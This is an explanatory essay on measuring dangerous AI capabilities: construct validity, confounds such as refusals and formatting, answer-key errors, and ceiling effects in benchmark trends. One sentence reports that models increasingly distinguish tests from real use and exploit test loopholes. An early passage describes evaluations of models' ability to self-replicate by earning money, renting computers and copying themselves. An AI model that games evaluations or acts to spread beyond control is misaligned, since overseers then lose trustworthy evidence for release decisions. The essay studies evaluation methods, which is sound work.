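# Separating Dangerous Capabilities from General Competence in AI Evaluations

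## What dangerous capability evaluations measure, and why their trends are hard to read

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help to cause serious harm. Evaluators might ask the model questions about hazardous biology, set it to work on a practice computer network, or have it argue with volunteers about a political issue, and then record how well it did. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large amounts of text and can do many kinds of work. The tests exist because of this breadth. A company that trains a model to write better software may also make it better at writing attacks on software, whether or not it intends to.

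The approach took its present shape in 2023, when Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test for nine kinds of dangerous ability, including cyber-offence, persuasion and manipulation, acquiring weapons, and building new AI systems. They kept these tests separate from alignment evaluations, which look at whether a model would put its abilities to harmful use. As a rule of thumb, they said developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's wishes. Few such tests existed at the time. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), most evaluation suites covered general capabilities rather than specific risks, and testers looked for dangerous ones largely through made-to-order methods such as red-teaming,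 in which they try to provoke the behaviour that worries them.

Definitions of "capability" vary. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an attacker progress from a first question to a harmful outcome. It therefore measures a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to repeated manipulation, and how usable its answers are once that resistance fails. The study tested twelve commercial models, released over 41 months, on chemistry and biology. Knowledge rose within every developer's family of models, trends in resistance differed between families, and the severity of the answers that got through did not fall. Whether danger appears to be rising therefore depends on which of the three is measured.

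Evaluators can test a model without its safeguards to reduce the risk of mistaking a refusal for an inability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, describes tests on "helpful-only" versions, from which the company had removed the safeguards and the training against harmful behaviour.

### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers do much of this testing themselves. Their staff know how the model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders who use a customer's interface. Government institutes also run tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation took part in the biology and cyber assessments of Opus 4.6, and the UK AI Security Institute runs cyber tests on leading models. Independent evaluators include METR, a nonprofit. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release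 for the ability to spread on their own, which would involve steps such as earning money, renting computers and running copies of themselves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time.

The results inform decisions about whether to train a model further, whether to release it and how closely to guard it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such evaluations. They usually do this by checking the results against capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares policies from companies including Microsoft, Amazon and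 Meta, describes these thresholds as the points at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts by identifying such levels. The protections include tighter security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy) and limits on what users can get the model to do. The policies commit companies to stop deployment if a model develops a worrying ability before the protections are ready.

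Customers can see some of these decisions. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

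Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can require judgment as well as scores. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to do everything that an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company does. Before testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had set scores below which it could easily rule this ability out, and the model roughly reached them. Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the whole job. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling such thresholds out with confidence was getting harder.

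Much the same happened nine months later with biology. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed the next biology threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents at length, agreed with the decision. But Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the numbers go up with each model, that the company then makes a judgment, and that nobody outside knows what higher number would have changed it. Naming that number is hard without first knowing what contributes to such a rise.

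### What lies behind a score

Many evaluations are benchmarks, which give every model the same set of tasks and have a rule for marking the answers. Each task is called an item, and may be a four-choice question that takes seconds or a hacking exercise that takes hours. The score summarizes performance across all the items, often as the share the model got right or as an average mark. Scores for successive models, ordered by release date or size, form a trend.

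The target construct is the ability that a test's designers want to measure, and a score can be a poor measure of it. In R-Judge, a benchmark of safety judgment, a model reads records of AI systems at work and judges whether each one is unsafe. The scoring rule rewards catching unsafe records but gives no direct credit for clearing safe ones. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated that a program that answered "unsafe" every time, without reading the records, would score 0.69 out of 1. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could to some degree tell unsafe records from safe ones.

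A flaw like that is easy to see once somebody looks. Other influences on a score are more ordinary and harder to isolate. An example from outside AI makes them clearer.

Suppose a town holds a yearly contest for the most persuasive essay, and the entrants are still learning the language. Persuasion is the target construct, the ability the contest is meant to measure. But an essay that ignores the question, wanders off topic, or is too incoherent to follow will get a low mark, however good the writer's case would have been in their own language. Following the instruction, staying on topic, being coherent, and using the right format make up task fluency, the minimum that a task demands of any answer. Some entrants also read widely and reason well, and would probably come out near the top in a history exam too. They have general competence, the broad ability that makes a person or a model better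 at most tasks.

General competence and task fluency tend to grow together, which is one reason people confuse them. But once an essay is readable and on topic, there is little to gain from more fluency, while general competence can keep rising. Some of that competence is part of persuasion itself, since a writer who reasons better will find better arguments. The organiser of a persuasion contest might reasonably want marks that ignore spelling, but ignoring reasoning as well would be odd. Where to draw the line depends on what the organiser wants the marks for.

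The same difficulty arises with models. When asked for a persuasive article, a weak model may return a list of headings, lose track of its point, or repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. A later model writes a complete article. Readers will correctly find the later model's average answer more persuasive, but the gain may be weak evidence that the model is better at arguing.

General competence affects results even on tests that look unrelated. Wang and colleagues ranked 20 models by their combined results on two tests of academic knowledge, and again by their success at a set of retail tasks, in which a model has to carry a conversation through to the correct result. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. General competence probably affects tests for dangerous abilities too. Shevlane and colleagues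 expected the results of such tests to correlate often with a model's overall capabilities, and worried that companies that shared them would reveal to competitors who was ahead.

### Four readings of a trend

Suppose the average mark in an essay contest has risen five years in a row. The entrants may have learned to argue, or they may have learned the language well enough that the judges now finish essays they would once have given up on. In the next town's contest, marks have been flat for years. The writers there may have stopped improving, or they may have become so good that nearly everyone gets the maximum of ten and further improvement can't raise the marks.

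A trend in a dangerous capability evaluation is open to the same readings, and each wrong one has its own cost.

If a score rises because the dangerous ability is increasing, but a decision-maker attributes the rise to fluency, they will release the model with safeguards that suited a weaker one. They may discover the mistake only when somebody misuses the model.

When a score rises because of task fluency, the likely mistake is to read the rise as growing danger. The company then restricts a model it could have left open, and biologists and security staff lose access to it for legitimate work. Forecasts also come out too high, because gains from fluency stop once nearly every answer is complete and on topic, and extrapolating them predicts a level of danger that fluency alone cannot produce. Fluency gains can still do harm. If one model writes a usable piece of propaganda half the time and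 its successor does so every time, a propagandist gets twice as many usable pieces from the same number of requests. But the best pieces are no more persuasive than before, so the model is no closer to a threshold for exceptional persuasive power.

Decision-makers can misread flat scores in two ways. If the ability has levelled off but they blame the test, they will waste money on harder tests and perhaps delay useful work by keeping restrictions that nobody needs. Concluding that the ability has stopped growing when the test is too easy is usually much worse, because the model can pass the threshold without its score changing, and the scores give nobody a reason to look again. Shevlane and colleagues recommended a wide range of difficulty in these tests so that researchers could follow an ability as it approached a dangerous level.

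Benchmark scores often level off. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 widely used benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, and found that in 29 of them the leading models scored so close together that the results did little to distinguish them. The paper calls this saturation when the scores are near the top of the scale and stagnation when they are lower. The level at which scores flatten is only weak evidence of what the models can do. Models near the top may have mastered everything the test was designed to cover, in which case the flat score is informative. Models lower down may be better than their scores suggest, because some benchmarks reject correct answers, as happened with a number of programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a saturated test may still measure weaker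 models well, so a test that no longer helps a leading developer could serve a smaller one for years.

Real trends often mix these causes, and there are others. Test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the score then reflects memory. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a score can rise or fall while the ability stays the same.

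Experiments reviewed by Bengio and colleagues found that AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but it would take a separate experiment to tell whether a larger model persuades better or only completes the task more often. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cybersecurity tasks leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. A saturated cyber test would miss this rise, which could reflect skill at attacking, a general improvement at long tasks, or both.

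## Construct validity: what must hold for a score to show danger

A psychologist who sees a child's test score rise from one year to the next faces the same uncertainty, because the child may reason better or may have got used to tests. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so the psychologist needs evidence that links it to the child's answers. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct, in this case reasoning. Under the American professional standards for testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, evidence and theory must support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use.

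### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discussed qualities, such as anxiety, that have no accepted standard of measurement. In their account, such a quality, or construct, gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by checking the correlations that the network predicts.

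They give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or, equally, academic ambition. Scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. If the test measured ambition, scores should also correlate with social class and career aims, but they barely do. Together, these results make anxiety a much better explanation than ambition.

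Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score rather than to the test itself. On this view, validity is a judgment of how well the evidence supports an interpretation and the actions based on it, and that evidence includes the social consequences of testing. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, developed this into a procedure in which evaluators state the claim and everything it assumes, then look for evidence for and against each assumption, with more support needed for more ambitious claims.

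Some specialists think the word "validity" should not cover both what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that these are separate concerns that need different methods. The distinction matters for AI policy because a test could measure hacking skill very well and a company could still be wrong to withhold a model based on the result.

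*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other tests may be useful clues, but they do not make a test valid. Researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores.

These accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same test. Suppose evaluators quiz 20 models on laboratory methods to find out how well each could coach a novice through an experiment. The scores correlate 0.8 with ratings given by biologists who watched the models coach. But the questions come from textbooks, and the larger models score higher because they remember more of the text. Larger models also coach better, but that is because they are better at keeping track of a long conversation.

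A follower of Cronbach and Meehl would count the 0.8 in the quiz's favour, since the network predicts it, and would ask for more evidence. Borsboom and colleagues would have to reject the quiz as a measure of coaching, because skill at coaching does not affect the scores. The quiz may still be a good measure of textbook knowledge. Messick and Kane would want to know how the evaluators plan to use the scores. The scores could help the evaluators choose which models to put through an expensive trial with novices, but a low score would be a poor reason to declare a model safe.

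The disagreement matters in practice when someone trains a model on more textbooks. Its quiz score rises but it coaches people no better than before, so the correlation that supported the quiz no longer holds. Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem with intelligence tests, writing that a rise in a pupil's score after coaching counts in favor of the test if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, and against it if only the score does.

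### Telling two abilities apart

Convergent evidence shows that two tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant evidence shows that tests of different abilities disagree as much as they should. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out that every test combines an ability with a format, and that people can differ in how well they handle the format. To separate the effects of ability and format, researchers need to test at least two abilities using at least two formats.

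The invented figures below show correlations between test scores across a group of models that each took a quiz and a practical task in both cybersecurity and biology. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how consistent a test's scores are when it is repeated.

| | Cyber quiz | Biology quiz | Cyber task | Biology task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber quiz | (0.90) | | | |
| Biology quiz | 0.80 | (0.92) | | |
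| Cyber task | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.85) | |
| Biology task | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | (0.83) |

The cyber quiz correlates at 0.60 with the cyber task, and the biology quiz at 0.55 with the biology task. This is convergent evidence, and it would probably satisfy an evaluator who checked nothing else. Both figures slightly exceed 0.50, the correlation between tests that share neither ability nor format.

Campbell and Fiske further require a test to correlate more strongly with another test of the same ability than with tests of other abilities in the same format. The quizzes fail this requirement. The cyber quiz correlates 0.80 with the biology quiz but only 0.60 with the cyber task, so a good part of what it measures is skill at quizzes. The correlations in the 0.50s probably reflect general competence. Campbell and Fiske's remaining requirement, that abilities relate to one another in the same pattern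 whatever the format, can be checked only with three or more abilities.

Tests of people have failed this way. In the 1930s the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with one of mental alertness. In the part of the data that Campbell and Fiske reprint, three social intelligence subtests correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. Each correlated at least as strongly (0.31 to 0.48) with the mental alertness subtest of the same type. The results gave no evidence that social intelligence is a separate ability.

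Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score the target construct explains, because the square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant, and the true figure is between 36% and 84%. The upper limit depends on the definition, because someone who thinks creativity requires knowledge would not subtract the 16%.

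### Whether benchmarks need a network

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) proposes that AI researchers adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account and draw up the network before they write any test. For reasoning, the paper starts from a theory of human abilities with three levels: narrow tasks such as continuing a number series, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then check across many models whether this score rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence, as the theory predicts.

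Freiesleben objects to the causal account on the grounds that nobody has shown what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Research that traces models' behaviour to their internal parts has mostly explained narrow abilities, such as addition. Messick's and Kane's approach avoids this difficulty, but Freiesleben thinks it offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

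The proposal has its own problems. Psychologists have had Cronbach and Meehl's advice since 1955, but according to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few have used networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Schimmack wants psychologists to start using networks this way. In reply to a related worry, Freiesleben argues that the work is easier with models because researchers can give one model any number of tests. Borrowing a theory of human minds is riskier. Some studies suggest that language models reason very well but have poor working memory, which could mean that the tests are bad or that the theory does not fit models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

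Model size also makes validity harder to test. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the underlying abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores with the usual statistical methods are often proxies for size. If size raises nearly every score, a predicted positive correlation will appear even between invalid tests. Predicting no correlation would be a much harder test, but sound benchmarks might fail it too because size raises both scores. Adjusting statistically for general competence could help, though it can also remove part of the ability being measured.

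*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) instead follows Kane and lists the assumptions behind each inference from a benchmark. The two approaches are compatible, and Freiesleben expects the network account to need Messick's and Kane's ideas once researchers consider the legal or ethical implications of scores. Dangerous capability evaluations already have such implications. A network can help evaluators define "persuasion" or "hacking". But Kane's approach is more useful for judging danger, because a network covers only the abilities of models, and whether those abilities matter to an attacker depends on the attacker.

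### Scores that are too low or too high

Messick names two ways a test can go wrong and thinks every assessment has both. Construct underrepresentation means that the test misses important parts of the target construct. A persuasion test made up only of single essays, for example, leaves out conversation. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the target construct causes differences in scores. It can make a test too hard for some test-takers, as when poor readers fail a history exam because its prose is difficult, or too easy, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test.

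Refusals make a test harder in this sense. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of the questions on a hazardous biology test, but refuses 30% of the questions at random. It scores 56%. Its successor can answer the same share but refuses only 10%, so it scores 72%. The 16-point rise comes entirely from the change in refusals. If the successor had also refused 30%, both scores would have been too low, but the comparison would have been fair.

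Weak elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's best performance, has the same effect. Evaluators may write a confusing prompt, withhold tools that an attacker would have, or allow only one attempt. In tests for dangerous capabilities, Phuong and colleagues ran repeated trials and found that the highest scores came from answers the models rarely gave, so a single attempt would usually have missed what the models could do. Unequal effort is a particular risk when measuring trends. If evaluators spend a month getting the best out of a new model but spent only an afternoon on the old one, part of the rise in scores comes from the extra effort.

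Guessing, by contrast, raises scores. On a four-choice quiz, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. A model that knows half the answers gets 62.5%, and one that knows nothing gets 25%. An older model might know nothing and also score zero because it fails to reply with a letter, so learning to follow the format would by itself raise its score by about 25 points.

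Leaked answers also make a test too easy. Models have done significantly worse on new problems like those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, probably because the originals were in their training data.

Errors that lower a score are usually more dangerous than errors that raise it, because they make a capable model look harmless. Evaluators can find many of them by reading the model's failed attempts. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about a mathematics test, where a low score no longer means that students are bad at mathematics if they often misread the questions.

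### Is coherence part of persuasion?

Refusals and formatting errors are fairly easy to classify as irrelevant when a test is meant to measure knowledge. Coherence is harder to classify in a persuasion test, because an incoherent article persuades fewer people.

Messick discusses a similar case. Skill at communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted. He says much the same of reading skill, which distorts a test of subject knowledge but is relevant when the aim is to predict performance in a job that requires reading.

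For persuasion, let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are coherent enough to use, and *e* the average change of opinion that a usable answer produces. If unusable answers change nobody's mind, the average effect of a request is *p* × *e*. A model with *p* = 0.6 and *e* = 5 points has an average effect of 3 points. If its successor is always coherent and has the same *e*, its average effect is 5 points.

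For automatic propaganda that nobody checks, the relevant measure is *p* × *e*. Coherence is part of that construct, and the danger has grown by two thirds. For a threshold of exceptional persuasive power, only *e* counts, and the danger has not changed. A campaign whose staff discard bad drafts is closer to the second case, because incoherent drafts waste staff time but do not reach readers.

The same reasoning applies to refusals. They greatly affect what an ordinary customer can get from the model today, but not what a thief could do with a stolen copy after removing its safeguards.

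If the answer depends on the definition, a developer can wait for the results and then choose a definition under which the rise does not count, and a critic can choose one under which it does. Evaluators can prevent most of this by fixing the construct and its intended use before the test, and by publishing *p* and *e* separately so that readers with a different concern can work out their own answer. People who define the construct differently will still disagree about whether the test is valid. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, evidence that a test of aggressiveness detects repressed hostility will satisfy someone who counts that as aggression, but will count against the test for someone who means only open attack.

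### A review of 445 benchmarks

Many benchmark designers leave such matters unsettled. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its subject.

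Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 21.1% required a structured output format, which can by itself make a model fail a question it could otherwise answer. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

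The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, including many of developers' dangerous capability evaluations. The review is good evidence about the habits of the field that produces those evaluations, but weaker evidence about any particular test, since a benchmark can be sound even if its designers never discuss validity.

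### From a higher score to a greater danger

Somebody who concludes that danger has risen because a score has risen relies on four premises:

1. The items are a fair sample of the ability.
2. The score rose because the ability rose.
3. The ability carries over outside the test.
4. The ability is what limits an attacker.

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of this kind of argument to a bridge of several spans, which can fail if any one span does. If the argument fails, the score is no longer a good reason to think that the danger has grown, but the failure does not show that the model is harmless.

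A benchmark's items may be a poor sample of the ability it is meant to measure, because designers tend to pick questions that are easy to obtain and mark. The parts of the ability they leave out may be the ones that matter. For example, a written biology test can miss what people learn from watching experiments go wrong. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from readily available datasets and another 27.0% took some of them from such datasets. A better procedure is to describe the full range of tasks first, have specialists look for gaps, and draw items at random from every part of the range. A second team could then build its own test from the same description. If the two tests show different trends, at least one of them is a poor sample.

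Even with a fair sample, the rise in score may have come from anything else that changed between the models, including refusals, formatting, elicitation, leaked answers and general competence. Evaluators can sort each model's failures by cause, then repeat the comparison with unpublished items, equal elicitation effort and no safeguards. Bean and colleagues also recommend testing formatting skill separately and allowing retries. If a gap between the models remains after these steps, task fluency is unlikely to explain it. General competence is harder to rule out, and evaluators may need to compare models of equal overall ability on individual items.

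A model that does well on a test may do worse in real conditions, because a practice network may have no defenders and a quiz question has a known answer. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a better guide to which model is ahead than to how often a model will be right elsewhere. Capability thresholds, however, concern absolute levels. A company could learn from a ranking that its new model hacks better than the last one without learning whether either could break into a hospital's network. Evaluators would need to try several models under realistic conditions and check how well the test scores predict each model's level of performance as well as the order.

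Finally, the ability may be real but make little difference because the attacker is stuck on something else. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, and a group has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 1% chance of completing the last, obtaining a rare material. Its overall chance of success is about 0.7%. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises the overall chance to about 0.8%. A model that raises the chance of obtaining the material to 10% raises the overall chance to about 7%, though its gain on a test might be no larger than the first model's.

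Accounts of failed attacks and the judgment of specialists can help identify the limiting step. More direct evidence comes from measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. The experiment should cover as much of the task as possible, because testing only the steps where the model is useful cannot show whether it helps people complete the whole task. Researchers cannot ethically let people carry out a real attack, so they have to use harmless substitutes and need some reason to think that the results carry over to real attacks.

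## Ceiling effects: when a flat score hides a growing ability

Even after evaluators have dealt with refusals, weak prompts and leaked answers, they can misread a flat trend because the test may have become too easy. A ceiling effect occurs when a test has too few items hard enough to distinguish strong test-takers, so their scores bunch together near the top, as when nearly every entrant in the essay contest gets ten out of ten.

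Scores start to bunch together well below full marks, and a simple model from psychological testing shows how much growth this can hide.

### How steady growth becomes a plateau

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items on one scale. A common version, the two-parameter model, gives the probability *P* that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

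*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The item's discrimination, *a*, controls how quickly that chance rises as ability increases relative to difficulty.

Suppose a test has 40 items, all with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, and a developer's models gain one unit of ability every year, starting from 0. Each unit multiplies the odds of success on every item by about 4.5. In the first year, the expected score rises from 50% to 82%. In the third year, as ability goes from 2 to 3, it rises only from 95% to 99%. On a chart of scores, the developer's progress seems rapid at first and then almost stops.

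The scores also become less precise measures of ability. An item's information, which measures how much the answer helps in estimating ability, is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). It is greatest when *P* is one half and close to zero when success is almost certain. The standard error of the ability estimate, or its typical error, is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

| Ability | Expected score | Information from 40 items | Standard error of ability |
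|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 22.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 82% | 13.4 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 95% | 4.1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 99% | 1.0 | 1.01 |

In the first year the developer's model gains 12.7 correct answers on average, more than three times the typical chance variation in the difference between two scores. In the third year it gains 1.5, about the same as the chance variation. A model at ability 3 has a 64% chance of getting all 40 items right. A perfect score gives a rough lower limit on ability but no upper limit, since a model at ability 4 or 10 would be even more likely to get one. A run of near-perfect scores is therefore compatible with no growth, the same growth as before, or faster growth.

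### Saturation, stagnation and human-level scores

When the leading models' scores bunch together, the cause may be saturation or, at lower scores, what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Stagnation can come from a limitation that current models share, noisy marking or flawed items, and it may end when developers find a better way to train models. Saturation and stagnation can be hard to tell apart because a benchmark's true ceiling is rarely known.

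A model can outperform human experts on a test without reaching the test's ceiling. If experts average 70% and three models score 75%, 83% and 91%, all three beat the experts, but the scores still separate the models. Comparing models with experts may help show how dangerous they are, but it does not show whether the test still has enough difficult items to distinguish between models.

To measure bunching, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, and divide it by an estimate of the gap's standard error. For a benchmark with *n* items:

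*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

Their saturation index, exp(−*R*²), is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large. They count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of their 60 benchmarks reached that level.

This formula uses √*n* where the usual formula for a standard error uses *n*. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the usual formula the size of the largest ones would dominate the result. For a benchmark with 400 items on which the best model scores 96% and the fifth-best 93%, their formula treats the 400 items as if they were 20 and gives an index of 0.84, which is high saturation. The index would be 0.03 if all 400 items were counted, and 0.99 if the formula ignored the size of the test.

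The researchers' own checks also showed that the results depended on how they measured saturation. They sorted the benchmarks into five bins, from very low to very high saturation. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin when they counted every item, and 23.3% when they ignored test size. When they compared the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% stayed. Most benchmarks that moved went to a neighbouring bin, and the ranking of benchmarks changed little (the rank correlations were 0.88 to 0.92). The claim that nearly half of these benchmarks are saturated is therefore a rough estimate, and less reliable than a claim that one benchmark is more saturated than another.

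The index does not show how high the scores are, either. If the two models in the example scored 50% and 47%, the index would rise from 0.84 to 0.96. Readers have to look at the scores to tell saturation from stagnation, and the 29 benchmarks may include some of each.

Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the benchmark properties together and found that age and size had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks were more saturated, while larger ones were less saturated. The age effect is modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and this trend on its own was not statistically significant. The size effect is partly due to the formula, because more items make *R* larger for the same gap.

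Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference, and neither did the number of citations once the researchers allowed for age. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence. The result is still plausible, because keeping questions secret helps prevent the answers from entering training data but does not make the questions harder.

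Stagnation may also be permanent on some tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that prompts often leave out information that determines the best answer, such as the reader's taste, and that this limits how reliable any model can be. When Majumdar applied the saturation index to different types of task, the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores, but on most writing benchmarks the leading models were bunched well below the maximum. This pattern fits the theory, although inconsistent marking of written work could also produce it. Scores on a persuasion test might level off for a related reason if some readers will not change their minds whatever they read.

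### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key also create a ceiling below 100%. If a tenth of the key is wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90%, and evaluators may conclude that it still gets the hardest tenth of the questions wrong.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI models 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They initially thought that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had got several wrong. After consulting the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every disputed case. With web access, it solved 49 of the 50 problems.

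Astra solved all but one of the problems, so the test can measure almost no further improvement in it. No model solved the remaining problem, whose intended solution involves a play on the question's wording. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, three fewer than Astra, but with so few problems and a single run per model, that gap could easily be chance. The experts had tried to supply the hardest problems they could, yet the benchmark was close to saturated when it came out. It still works for weaker models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27.

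Faulty answer keys and marking can hide much larger differences. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to audit six physics benchmarks. On the three from public sources, the auditors examined 152 apparent failures and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong keys or bad marking. In one case, the marking program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6*P*/18.

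The auditors' cleanest comparison is on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter physics. They repaired 29 problems, dropped one, and used the same grader before and after. The average score of GPT-5.6-Sol, another OpenAI model, rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Its score also rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, but that comparison is less fair. The auditors looked for faults only in questions the model had failed on every attempt, and dropped the faulty ones. Questions it had got right for bad reasons stayed in, so the new score is probably too high.

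On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level problems, the published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues audited the benchmark and reported a corrected score of 87.5% on the 54 problems they kept. Most of this difference came from the marking. The score was already 82.6% on the 56 problems they audited when they marked the answers against their own experts' solutions, before repairing any questions.

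In a dangerous capability evaluation, errors in the answer key can create a false ceiling, which makes a model seem far from mastering material it may already know. Evaluators can catch many of these errors by asking specialists to recheck the items where strong models' answers differ from the key. They should also recheck a sample of the answers marked correct, because rechecking only those marked wrong can raise the score but never lower it.

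### Correcting for the ceiling statistically

If scores have already reached a test's ceiling, evaluators can try to estimate the growth it has hidden. Economists use Tobit models for data with a hard upper or lower limit. A Tobit model assumes that each recorded score reflects an underlying score with no limit, and it treats a score at the ceiling as "at least this high".

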